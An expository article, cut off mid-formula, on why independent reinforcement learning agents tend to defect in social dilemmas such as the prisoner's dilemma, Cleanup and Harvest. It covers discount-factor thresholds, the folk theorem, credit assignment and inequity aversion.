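# Why learning agents fail to cooperate in social dilemmas without contracts, reputation or other outside support

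## Social dilemmas, learning agents and the argument that they need outside support

In a social dilemma, each participant has an incentive to act selfishly, but everyone ends up worse off if all do so than if all cooperate. The usual example is a shared fishing ground, where each boat earns more by taking more fish, but the stock collapses if every boat does so. *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) lists the atmosphere, public infrastructure and healthcare among the other things that depend on people overcoming such incentives.

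Computer scientists study the same situations with artificial agents that learn by trial and error, each for its own reward. These agents usually learn to defect (take the selfish option), and they all earn less than they would have by cooperating (making an individual sacrifice for the joint benefit). Many researchers conclude that such agents need outside help, such as enforced contracts or a public record of who has behaved well. Their explanation has several separate parts, and a reader could reasonably accept some and reject others.

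### The basic games

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, player A's payoff comes first and player B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same numbers in *CoopEval* and explain that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. So A always earns 1 more by defecting, getting 3 instead of 2 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same holds for B. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing its own, even though both would get 2 instead of 1 if they both cooperated.

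Agents have two motives to defect here, which Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) call greed and fear in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Greed is the desire to exploit a cooperator, which gives a payoff of 3 instead of the 2 from mutual cooperation. Fear is the desire to avoid cooperating with a defector, which gives 0 instead of the 1 from mutual defection.

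In the stag hunt, the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Nobody gains by deserting a partner who is hunting the stag, but a hunter who tries for the stag alone gets nothing. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so the players' problem is whether to trust each other. Two learning agents that settle on hares have missed an outcome that would have given both more reward and that neither would have wanted to abandon, whereas an agent that defects in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma has made no mistake by the standard of its own reward.

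Dilemmas with more than two players are mostly of two types. In a public goods dilemma, each player must give up something of their own to provide a good that everyone shares. In the three-player version that Tewolde and colleagues use, everyone earns 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but a lone free-rider earns 2 while the two contributors earn 1 each. In a commons dilemma, the shared resource already exists, and players are tempted to take too much of it.

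### How a learning agent changes its behaviour

A reinforcement learning agent observes its surroundings, picks an action, receives a number called a reward, and repeats. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to collect more reward over time.

Q-learning, one of the standard methods, works with a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. After every step the agent corrects the estimate:

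Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the agent's new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action available in that state. The bracket is the difference between the agent's new estimate and its old one, and α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. Most of the time the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally it explores by trying one at random. Policy gradient methods, the other main family, adjust the policy directly and make an action more likely when it led to more reward than expected. For cooperation, the two families are alike because both make an action more frequent when the agent's own reward rises after it.

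The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay. The agent tries to maximise its discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Leibo and colleagues set γ at 0.99 by default, so a reward 100 steps away counted for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

Researchers model a world shared by several agents as a Markov game. The game has a state, such as the positions of the agents and the food. Each agent sees some or all of the state and acts. Their combined actions determine, perhaps with an element of chance, the next state and each agent's reward. The prisoner's dilemma is a special case with only one state.

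The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is to give each one an ordinary single-agent learning method and let it treat the other agents as part of the environment. Agents trained this way are called independent learners. Leibo and colleagues describe this setup as a kind of bounded rationality, because the agents do not reason about one another's learning. Q-learning provably finds the best policy in a finite world with fixed rules, given suitable step sizes. That guarantee does not cover independent learners, because each agent's environment changes as the others learn (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023, *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*).

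Independent learners in the prisoner's dilemma learn to defect. Suppose A cooperates with probability x and B with probability y. From the table, A's expected payoff is 1 + 2y − x. A controls only x, so every improvement to A's policy lowers x. B's learning lowers y in the same way. If both start at one half, each earns 1.5 at first and 1 once both always defect. If x and y were always equal, each agent's payoff would be 1 + x, and cooperating more would raise it. An independent learner's update doesn't represent any such link between x and y.

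Experiments on small games of this sort match the algebra. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), the learners defected in several of these dilemmas when left alone. They cooperated once the experimenters added a planning agent that could give extra rewards and penalties, but in some of the games cooperation became unstable when the intervention stopped.

### Dilemmas that play out over time

Cooperating in a real dilemma usually takes many choices over time. Looking after a fishery, for example, takes a whole season of behaviour, including not doing some things. Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma to capture this. It is a Markov game in which cooperating and defecting are entire policies, so an agent has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to.

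Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave a definition that works for any number of players, N. It begins by sorting policies into a cooperating set and a defecting set. In slightly simplified notation, let C(k) be the average return of a cooperator when k of the other players cooperate, and let D(k) be the same for a defector. The game is a sequential social dilemma when these conditions hold:

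- Mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection: C(N−1) > D(0).
- Mutual cooperation pays more than cooperating alone among defectors: C(N−1) > C(0).
- Fear, greed or both are present. Fear means that D(k) > C(k) when few others cooperate. Greed means that D(k) > C(k) when many others do.

A graph of C and D against k is called a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling. For each number of cooperating partners on the horizontal axis, the higher line shows the better choice for one more player. The defection line is higher at the right-hand end if the game has greed, and at the left-hand end if it has fear. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the defection line rises from 1 to 3 and the cooperation line from 0 to 2, so defection is better throughout.

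A sequential social dilemma is intertemporal if, over any sufficiently short period, an individual earns the most by defecting. The damage to the group comes later. Most of the argument about learning agents concerns games of this kind.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues studied two such games, which have since become standard tests. In both, five agents move around a grid, each seeing only the area near it, and an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects.

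Cleanup is a public goods dilemma. Apples grow in a field, and waste builds up in a river elsewhere on the map. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples appear, and none appear once it covers 40 per cent of the river. Every episode starts with the river just past that point, so an agent has to leave the field and clean, which earns no reward, before any agent can eat.

Harvest is a commons dilemma in which an apple regrows on an empty spot with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. The chance per step is 5 per cent with three or more neighbours, 2 per cent with two, 0.5 per cent with one and zero with none. An empty spot therefore takes about 20 steps on average to refill if it keeps three or more neighbours, and about 200 if it keeps only one. Each agent does best in the short run by picking as fast as it can, but a patch that the agents pick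 bare stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps.

In both games, an agent can also fire a beam that fines another agent 50 points and takes 1 point from the agent that fired it. Some versions of Harvest replace the fine with a time-out that temporarily removes the target from play. In those versions, the apple field can recover because agents have removed their rivals, not because they have learned restraint. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes this happening in earlier work with the time-out beam, where agents explored, then stripped the field, and finally learned to remove rivals so that the remaining agents could live off the regrowth.

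The ordinary learners that Hughes and colleagues used as a baseline did not find good outcomes in either game. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt both games to run much faster. In Cleanup, independent learners rewarded for their own apples scored 0, while the same algorithm scored 970 when all agents received a common reward. In the open-field version of Harvest, the scores were 67 and 420. Since the same algorithm could reach far better outcomes, it is hard to blame the failure on a weak method alone.

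The zero in Cleanup may reflect the agents' failure to discover cleaning rather than selfishness, since agents that never discover it never see an apple. One agent trying it alone would learn little, because Guo and colleagues found that apples grew only with at least three cooperators. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, avoided this problem by starting their Cleanup agents from a policy that could already clean and harvest. One recorded run showed behaviour much closer to what people usually mean by free-riding. Three of the seven agents cleaned at the start of the episode, stopped as soon as apples appeared, and resumed only when the apples ran out.

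The same two groups drew Schelling diagrams for Harvest and got different results. Guo and colleagues' diagram shows fear, meaning that an agent does better to defect if some others defect, but better to cooperate if everyone else cooperates. Willis and colleagues found that an agent always did better to defect, however many others cooperated. Each group used its own version of the game and trained its own cooperators and defectors, and a Schelling diagram compares only the policies it is given. The rules of Harvest alone therefore do not determine whether it is more like a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

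Both worlds are still used. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds hidden rules to them to test language-model agents, which also exhausted the apples in Harvest.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for expecting independent learners to fail in such games runs like this:

1. Defection pays an agent more now.
2. Cooperation repays the agent only later. To learn it, the agent must give enough weight to future rewards, and it must also solve the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which earlier action, and whose, caused a later reward.
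3. Trial and error seldom shows the agent that later reward, because it appears only when several agents cooperate for long enough.
4. The partners are learning too. What cooperation brings keeps changing as they change, and a standard learner ignores both this and its own influence on what they learn.

The conclusion is that standard learners settle on defection unless something is added.

Hughes and colleagues named two of the difficulties in this chain. Temporal credit assignment is the problem of connecting a defection that brings reward now with the harm it causes much later. Collective action is the problem of learning and coordinating policies as a group to avoid an equilibrium that is bad for every agent. Collective action includes both the need for several agents to cooperate at once and the difficulty of having partners who are also learning.

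None of this proves that learning agents need outside support, and researchers who draw that conclusion tend to hedge it. Du and colleagues write that cooperation in these settings "typically" requires additional mechanisms. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) describes independent learning as "often" ending in mutual defection unless somebody modifies the rewards or incentives. The hedges are right, because independent learners sometimes cooperate without such help. When Willis and colleagues trained them in Harvest and added players one at a time, groups of two to four kept the apples growing in every run, but groups of five to seven destroyed them. An agent that picks an apple keeps its whole value, while everyone shares the loss in regrowth, so the picker bears less of that loss as the group grows. In a small enough group, the immediate gain from defection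 may not be enough to prevent cooperation.

The argument also conflates two different kinds of failure. In a failure of incentives, the agent has correctly learned that it gets more reward by defecting, and a cleverer selfish agent would do the same. In a failure of learning, the agent would have got more reward by cooperating but never found out. Willis and colleagues found a nearly pure case of failed learning in a game about mushrooms. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, split equally among all five agents, so the eater gets only 0.4. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and over time an agent gets more reward by eating green ones, because it also benefits when the others eat the new growth. Independent learners that started in the five-player game ate red mushrooms almost exclusively. They learned the value of green ones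 only when the experimenters started with one player, who gets the full 2 from a green mushroom, and added the others gradually.

This game is not a social dilemma by the paper's own test, yet the learners still ended up with the poor outcome, so delayed rewards alone can cause it. This supports the argument's premise about late rewards, but it also means that agents getting stuck in defection is not by itself evidence that their incentives are the cause. A better learning method might be all they need.

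### What could be added

The conclusion says that something must be added, and it leaves open what.

One option is infrastructure, meaning anything outside the agents and the original game that supports cooperation, such as enforceable contracts, mediators, reputation records and sanctions. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda for the field, discusses such supports under the headings of commitments and institutions, which range from informal norms to legal systems. *Normative Modules* (2024) argues most forcefully for infrastructure. It argues that human cooperation depends heavily on organised punishment by third parties, and that most work on learning agents misses this by concentrating on the agents' algorithms.

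Designers can also change the agents' preferences. They might base each agent's reward partly on the group's, or, as Hughes and colleagues did, reduce an agent's reward when rewards are unequal. Such an agent is no longer selfish in the original sense. The apples and the river are the same, but the payoffs it learns from have changed, so the dilemma has changed too.

The last option keeps the reward selfish and changes the learning rule. A learning-aware agent's training takes into account that its behaviour changes what its partners learn. In the algebra above, such an agent could detect that y responds to x.

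These options overlap. A scheme in which agents give each other a fixed share of their rewards is a contract if they agree to it and enforce it, and a change of preferences if a designer builds it in. The distinction still affects how much the argument proves. If a better learning rule is enough, selfish agents need no outside support. To make the stronger claim that they need infrastructure, one must show why the other remedies are likely to fail or be unavailable. Tewolde and colleagues argue that one such remedy may be unavailable for language-model agents, because making them kinder by prompting or fine-tuning works only if the users and companies in charge choose to do it.

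Repetition is a borderline case of outside support. Tewolde and colleagues count repeated play as a mechanism for cooperation, alongside reputation, mediation and contracts, because they start from games that last a single round. In Cleanup and Harvest, the agents meet repeatedly within every episode, and cooperation can benefit an agent later only if the interaction continues. When asking whether learners can cooperate without outside support, it is therefore more natural to treat repetition as part of the game. In the repeated games that Tewolde and colleagues run, another round follows each one with a fixed probability, so the players never know which round is the last. Like the discount factor γ, that probability determines how much future rounds count relative to the current payoff.

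## How much the future must count before cooperation pays

The argument's first two premises concern incentives, so we can check them with arithmetic, without training any agents. Defection does give a higher immediate reward. Whether the later rewards of cooperation outweigh that gain depends on the discount factor, how soon a defection has consequences, and how bad they are. In the simplest repeated games, an agent needs surprisingly little patience for cooperation to be worthwhile.

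### A single round

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection is dominant, meaning that it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so a selfish agent that learns to defect has learned correctly.

Playing many rounds does not change this if the agents can observe nothing about earlier ones, because an agent's current choice then has no effect on what its partner does next. The future is worth the same whichever action the agent picks, so it does not affect which action is better. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, show that Q-learners in this position value cooperating less than defecting by exactly the cost of cooperating. In the payoff table used here that cost is 1, so the difference is 1 whether γ is 0 or 0.999. Q-learners with optimistic starting estimates can sometimes stay near cooperation, but only because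 they explore too little to find out what defection would bring.

### The grim-trigger threshold

Patience matters only if a partner's later behaviour depends on what the agent does now. The harshest policy that responds to the agent's past actions is grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever.

Suppose both players use it. An agent that keeps cooperating gets 2 in every round, which is worth

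2 + 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2/(1−γ).

An agent that defects gets 3 once. Its partner then defects for ever, and the best the agent can do is defect as well, for 1 per round. That is worth

3 + γ/(1−γ).

Cooperation is stable if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1−γ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2γ, so γ must be at least 1/2.

| γ | Cooperating for ever | Defecting now |
|---|---|---|
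| 0.4 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 102 |

Game theorists use four letters for the payoffs. T (temptation) goes to a lone defector, R (reward) to each of two cooperators, P (punishment) to each of two defectors, and S (the sucker's payoff) to a lone cooperator. The condition for any prisoner's dilemma is then

γ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The numerator is what an agent gains by defecting once, and the denominator is that gain plus R−P, the loss it suffers in each later round. A bigger temptation therefore raises the threshold, and a harsher punishment lowers it.

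Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, does the same calculation with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for which the threshold also happens to be 1/2. He warns that researchers who see defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 may have measured the game's threshold and learned nothing about their algorithm.

### How patient is patient enough?

The effective horizon is 1/(1−γ), the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² and so on. An agent values a steady reward as if it lasted that many steps with no discounting. If γ is instead the probability that another round follows, 1/(1−γ) is the expected number of rounds. A threshold of 1/2 gives a horizon of two rounds, while the default of 0.99 that Leibo and colleagues used gives 100, so impatience would be a poor explanation for defection in a repeated game like this one.

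That conclusion depends on the partner responding at once. Suppose the partner takes k steps to respond, and the defector collects 3 in each step before its income falls to 1. By the same algebra, the condition for cooperation becomes γᵏ ≥ 1/2. With γ at 0.99, the partner has to respond within 68 steps. If it takes 100, γ must be above 0.993.

Discounting matters in games like Harvest, where an apple can take 200 steps to regrow. When γ is 0.99, that apple is worth about 13 per cent as much as one collected now. A discount factor that seems high in a matrix game can therefore make an agent rather short-sighted in a game with many small steps. Even an agent that gives the distant loss enough weight still faces the separate problem of credit assignment.

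### Reciprocity needs memory

Grim trigger works only if an agent can tell whether its partner has defected. In a game whose state never changes, an agent without memory uses the same probabilities in every round, so it cannot reward or punish its partner. Two such agents can sustain only mutual defection, however patient they are.

Garrido-Merchán points out that one bit of memory is enough to change that. Recurrent neural networks have memory because they carry information forward from one step to the next. If an experimenter compares two algorithms and only one of them has a recurrent network, a difference in cooperation may come from what the policies can represent and not from how the agents learn.

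Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, worked out which simple policies could survive learning on both sides. They considered policies that depend only on the previous round and involve no randomness. The previous round has four possible outcomes, and a policy assigns an action to each, so there are 16 of them. The players take turns to learn the best reply to each other, and the question is which policies are best replies to themselves. Three are, over some range of discount factors:

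- Always defecting, at any γ.
- Grim trigger, when γ is above (T−R)/(T−P).
- Win-stay, lose-shift, when γ is above (T−R)/(R−P). This policy cooperates if both players did the same thing last time and defects if they did different things.

Under win-stay, lose-shift, a defection leads to one round of mutual defection, and then both players return to cooperating. With the payoffs used here, this punishment is too mild to deter defection. The defector gains 1 now and loses 1 in the next round, and the later loss always counts for less. The formula gives a threshold of 1, which γ never reaches, so grim trigger is the only one of the two cooperative policies left.

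Tit-for-tat, the policy of copying the partner's last move, is not on the list. Geng and colleagues explain that a sufficiently patient learner does best against a tit-for-tat partner by cooperating every time, even just after the partner has defected. So it learns to stop retaliating, and its partner can then learn to exploit it.

Random exploration also makes cooperation harder to sustain, because grim trigger punishes accidental defections as well as deliberate ones. By Geng and colleagues' formula, if each agent acts at random in 10 per cent of rounds, the threshold in this game rises from 0.5 to about 0.58. Above about 38 per cent, no discount factor is high enough.

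More patience can even make cooperation less stable. In a game where cooperating gives the partner four times what the cooperator gives up, again with 10 per cent random actions, grim trigger is unstable above a γ of about 0.93. A very patient agent stuck in mutual defection would rather keep offering to cooperate, in the hope that its partner will cooperate by accident at the same moment and restart mutual cooperation. But it is then no longer carrying out the punishment that grim trigger relies on. Win-stay, lose-shift has no such upper limit, and in the same game it is stable for any γ above about 0.43.

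### What the folk theorem guarantees

Grim trigger is one case of a much more general result, the folk theorem. Garrido-Merchán gives the version that Fudenberg and Maskin proved in 1986. It covers games that repeat without end and in which every player sees what the others did. Take any average payoffs that the players could jointly produce and that give each of them more than the others could hold it down to. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium delivers those payoffs. (The theorem also has two technical conditions, a shared source of randomness and enough variety in the possible payoffs.)

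In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a player can always secure 1 by defecting, so the theorem covers every feasible pair of average payoffs in which both exceed 1. Mutual cooperation, at 2 each, is one such pair. Suppose instead that B always cooperates while A defects in two of every five rounds. A then averages 2.4 and B averages 1.2. If each would respond to any departure from this pattern by defecting forever, B does better to accept it, because permanent defection would bring B's average down to 1. Two patient players can therefore be in equilibrium while one systematically exploits the other.

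Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every discount factor. If a partner is going to defect whatever happens, cooperating only lowers the agent's payoff by 1 per round. So the folk theorem shows that cooperation among selfish agents can be stable, but it does not predict that they will cooperate. As Garrido-Merchán argues, we learn almost nothing from a report that two agents "reached an equilibrium" of this game until we know which one.

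Cooperation also requires that the players not know which round is the last. If both knew, they would have nothing to lose by defecting in that round. Since they would then defect in the last round whatever happened before it, they would have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### When a depleted resource does the punishing

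In Harvest or a real fishery, an agent that defects may suffer even if no partner retaliates, because there is less left to take. Geng and colleagues study the simplest game with this feature. Two players meet repeatedly in a world that is either productive or degraded. Cooperating always lowers the player's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b_A when the world is productive, or by a smaller amount, b_B, when it is degraded. The world is productive in the next round if both players cooperate and degraded if either defects. The players see the state of the world but do not remember what anyone did.

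Suppose that both always cooperate. A player that defects once saves c now. In the next round its partner still cooperates, but the world is degraded, so the player receives b_B instead of b_A. Cooperating is better if

γ > c/(b_A − b_B).

Geng and colleagues ran simulations with a benefit of 5, a degraded benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, which give a threshold of 1/3. If the degraded benefit were 4.5, the threshold would be 2, and no amount of patience would make unconditional cooperation stable. The resource has to decline enough for the loss to deter defection.

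This setting differs from the ordinary repeated game in two ways. First, agents that always cooperate can be in equilibrium, which is impossible when only the partner can punish. Second, agents don't need to remember each other's actions, because they can see from the state of the world that somebody defected. This is relevant to Cleanup and Harvest, where an agent can see nearby waste or missing apples.

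A counterpart of grim trigger cooperates in the productive world and defects in the degraded one. It needs only γ > c/b_A, but it is fragile in the same way. After one accidental defection, both players keep defecting until they both cooperate by accident at the same time. Defecting in both worlds is also stable, whatever the discount factor, provided the agents rarely explore.

Larger groups are harder to keep together. In the group version, k players contribute to a public good. A contribution of c becomes r·c, which the group shares equally, and the multiplier r is r_A in the productive state and r_B in the degraded one. The chance that the productive world degrades equals the fraction of players who defect, so a lone defector adds a risk of only 1/k. It saves c(1 − r_A/k) and faces that small risk of a worse next round. For universal cooperation to be stable in both states, the main condition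 is

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B).

With the multipliers used in the simulations, 2.8 and 1.2, a group of four meets the condition only if γ is above 0.75. A group of five cannot meet it even if γ is 1, so making the agents more patient would not help. The group-size effect that Willis and colleagues found in Harvest has a similar cause, but the games differ too much to compare the exact numbers.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* extends the analysis to populations where agents know strangers by reputation, and a high discount factor helps cooperation there too. *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020) examines a related dilemma in which the environment may collapse. It studies time preferences together with the severity of the collapse and the number of actors, and the formulas above suggest why all three should be considered together.

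### Patience and what agents actually learn

These thresholds all concern whether agents that already cooperate would keep cooperating. Geng and colleagues call a set of policies stable if, at every observation, each agent's prescribed action has the highest discounted value as long as the others keep to their policies. Learners that start close enough to such policies will settle on them, but others may settle on defection, which is also stable.

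Experiments show that the discount factor, γ, affects what agents learn. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), Q-learners on a grid hardly cooperated when γ was 0.7 or less, whatever the size of their neighbourhoods. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a study in which raising γ made clusters of cooperators grow until everyone cooperated. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) and *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) found the same tendency, but their agents also had reputations, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of γ alone.

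But the threshold does not always predict what a particular learner will do. Usui and Ueda trained a Q-learner against a fixed grim-trigger partner, using payoffs for which the grim-trigger threshold is 0.4. The learner adopted grim trigger at γ = 0.9, as predicted, but also at γ = 0.2, where it would have earned more by defecting. After the learner's first defection, the partner defected for the rest of the run. The learner could therefore defect against a cooperating partner only once per run, so its estimate of the payoff from defecting stayed wrong and it cooperated even at γ = 0.2. When the experimenters made the partner err 1 per cent of the time, mutual cooperation could resume after a breakdown, and the learner got enough experience to learn to defect at γ = 0.2.

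The starting point also matters. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2019) studies learners in a world with two states, each with its own prisoner's dilemma. It removes chance from learning by assuming that agents average over infinitely many interactions before each update. Two agents that take turns exploiting each other in this game average a payoff of 5 each, while mutual cooperation never yields more than 4. The paper therefore describes the game as more of a coordination problem than a dilemma of cooperation.

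With a low discount factor γ, the learners defected in both states. Above a critical value of γ, they found the profitable alternation if one agent began with cooperation probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 in the two states and the other began with the reverse. If every probability began at exactly 0.5, they did not come close to alternating at any γ. This second result depends on exact symmetry, which a little noise would break. Without noise, two identical agents with the same starting policy always make the same changes, so they can never learn to take opposite roles.

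In another of their results, at γ = 0.45, actor-critic learners (a kind of policy gradient method) reached the alternation from one starting point and permanent defection from another. Learners using SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, earned almost 5 from both. The game and the discount factor were the same, so neither explains why only the SARSA learners reached the good outcome from the second starting point.

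Barfuss and colleagues also tested a two-state game that was a genuine dilemma. Learners that started from random play came to cooperate in it, but only when γ was large. When they played either state's game repeatedly by itself, they defected even with a large γ. This is good evidence that a changing environment can make patience useful to agents that cannot remember one another's actions.

Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, prove, under an assumption from complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm can bring independent learners accurately to even a loose form of equilibrium in every Markov game. The result holds for every fixed discount factor, so it rules out patience as a general solution. It concerns the worst case, though, and small games like these may still be easy.

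The simulations by Geng and colleagues most clearly separate whether cooperation is worth keeping from whether agents reach it. Their Q-learners began as defectors with a discount factor (γ) of 0.999, and many moved to cooperation. The high discount factor made cooperation worth keeping in the dilemmas, but the agents still needed luck to reach it. Geng and colleagues attribute the escape from defection to sampling noise. Each update used a limited batch of experience, so chance variation sometimes pushed the estimates out of the region where defection looked best. They tested this directly in a stag hunt, where agents escaped faster with smaller batches and stayed stuck with large ones.

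## Tracing a late consequence back to an early action

Even a very patient agent will keep defecting if it never connects its actions with their late effects. Suppose an agent in Harvest returns to a patch and finds it bare. The pick that ruined the patch may have happened hundreds of steps earlier, among dozens of picks that did no harm, and other agents were picking there too. The agent's only feedback is a drop in reward, which carries no information about its cause.

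### Which action, and whose

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier action caused a reward. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) illustrates it with chess, where a player gets a reward only at the end of the game and has to divide the credit for a win among all its moves. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem as learning an action's influence on an outcome from finite experience. The limit matters because an agent with unlimited experience could try everything often enough for chance to average out.

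Structural credit assignment is the problem of working out whose action was responsible for an outcome. Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, point out that it becomes entangled with temporal credit assignment when agents share a reward. In Cleanup, the two problems arise together even without shared rewards. Apples appear because some agent cleaned the river, but the agent that eats them may have been waiting in the field, and its learning rule then makes waiting more likely.

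Both problems are separate from discounting. An agent with γ = 1 values an apple 500 steps away as highly as one in front of it, but can still attribute that apple's failure to grow to the wrong action. An agent that discounts heavily might predict exactly how each pick will affect the patch and still strip it.

An agent that plans with an accurate model of the game can predict the effect of a pick before making it, even if it has never seen a bare patch. Most of the learners in these experiments are model-free, meaning they adjust their estimates or policies directly from their own experience.

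### Why delay weakens the signal

The Q-learning rule moves information backwards one step at a time. Suppose that sparing an apple now produces one extra apple 100 steps later, and that all estimates start at zero. After the first episode, only the estimate for the final step reflects the extra apple. The next episode updates the estimate for the step before that, and so on. The estimate for sparing the apple reflects the extra apple only after about 100 episodes, provided the agent passes through the same states each time.

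An agent can instead wait and credit each action with all the reward that followed it. This links the early decision to the late apple in a single episode, but it also credits that decision with any other reward received in between. Pignatelli and colleagues explain that learning from the agent's own estimates makes updates less noisy but introduces some bias, because the estimates may be wrong. Many practical methods combine the two approaches by adding up the real rewards for several steps and using an estimate for the rest.

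Noise in an agent's rewards can hide a delayed loss. Suppose picking a particular apple gives an agent 1 now but reduces its later reward by 2, so that it loses 1 overall, and its total reward per episode varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of 20. The agent sees the immediate gain every time it picks the apple. To detect the overall loss, it has to compare its average total reward across many episodes in which it picked the apple and many in which it didn't. It needs about 3,200 of each before the difference is twice its standard error, and four times as many if the standard deviation doubles. Real learners can pool experience from similar situations, so they may need far fewer episodes, but the immediate gain is still much easier to learn.

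Raising γ makes an agent care more about the distant future, but it also makes some nearer consequences harder to learn. If every step adds the same amount of independent noise, the variance of the discounted return is 1/(1−γ²) times that of one step, which is about 50 when γ is 0.99 and about 500 when it is 0.999. The higher γ multiplies the weight of an apple 200 steps away by about six, but the apple stands out from the noise only about twice as clearly. An effect 10 steps away becomes almost three times harder to distinguish from the noise.

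As Pignatelli and colleagues explain, most credit assignment methods also use recency as a guide and strengthen the actions closest to a reward, even if an earlier one was responsible. This is a particular problem when nothing the agent does between the responsible action and the outcome has any effect on that outcome, because the agent then has to learn to ignore a long run of irrelevant decisions. In Harvest, for example, once the last apple in a patch has gone, the agent's movements have no effect on that patch.

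### When everyone shares the harm

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, ran early experiments on a game much like Harvest. They first trained one Q-learning agent alone, on a map small enough that a single player acting at random would sometimes take every apple. With γ at 0.99, the agent learned to harvest efficiently without destroying the stock, even though regrowth was delayed.

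Groups of the same learners did much worse on a larger map. For roughly the first 900 episodes they acted at random, ate the apples they came across, and left plenty. Then they became good at finding apples. At the worst point they stripped the map about halfway through each episode and collected less than half as much as when they had acted at random. As in other games with a time-out beam, their returns recovered once they learned to use it to remove their rivals. This began around episode 1,500, and each removal lasted 25 steps. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

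In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could use the beam. It drove the others out of part of the map and harvested sustainably there, while the other eleven generally depleted the rest. An agent with its own territory bears all the harm from its overpicking, and rivals' picking doesn't obscure the effects of its own. Exclusion therefore both corrects the agent's incentives and simplifies structural credit assignment, so this result can't show which mattered more. The comparison between the lone learner and the group can't show this either, and it also used different maps.

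The earlier calculation can distinguish an agent that has not yet learned that picking hurts it from one that has correctly learned that picking benefits it. Suppose taking one apple now reduces the group's later harvest by ten, with the loss shared equally. In a group of five, the agent later loses two apples, so it does better by holding back, though it may need thousands of episodes to learn this. In a group of ten, it loses one apple and breaks even. In a group of twenty, it loses only half an apple, so an agent that keeps picking has learned correctly. As the group grows, each agent's loss first becomes harder to detect and eventually becomes too small to deter a selfish agent.

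Giving every agent the group's total reward removes the selfish incentive but makes it harder to tell whose actions earned the reward. Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Craftax*, tested this in a survival game where agents gather resources, make tools and fight enemies. The average return per agent fell as they added agents, and it fell more under a shared reward than when each agent received only its own. They attribute the difference to noisier credit assignment under the shared reward. The benefit of common interests can still outweigh this noise, as in *SocialJax*, where Cleanup scores were much higher under a common reward.

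### Inequity aversion as an early warning

If agents cannot learn from a late loss, a designer can give them a signal that arrives sooner. Hughes and colleagues tried this in 2018, with five agents in Cleanup and Harvest. The ordinary learners that had failed in both games used A3C, a policy gradient method in which 24 copies of each agent played in parallel. Hughes and colleagues compared them with agents that were penalized when rewards were unequal. They based the penalty on a model that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had developed to explain how people behave in laboratory games.

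Rewards in Cleanup and Harvest arrive at different times for different agents, so a comparison at any single step would mean little. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running total, e, that fades with time:

eₜ = γλeₜ₋₁ + rₜ

Here λ is a number that sets how quickly old rewards fade. Agent i then learns from an altered reward instead of its ordinary reward rᵢ:

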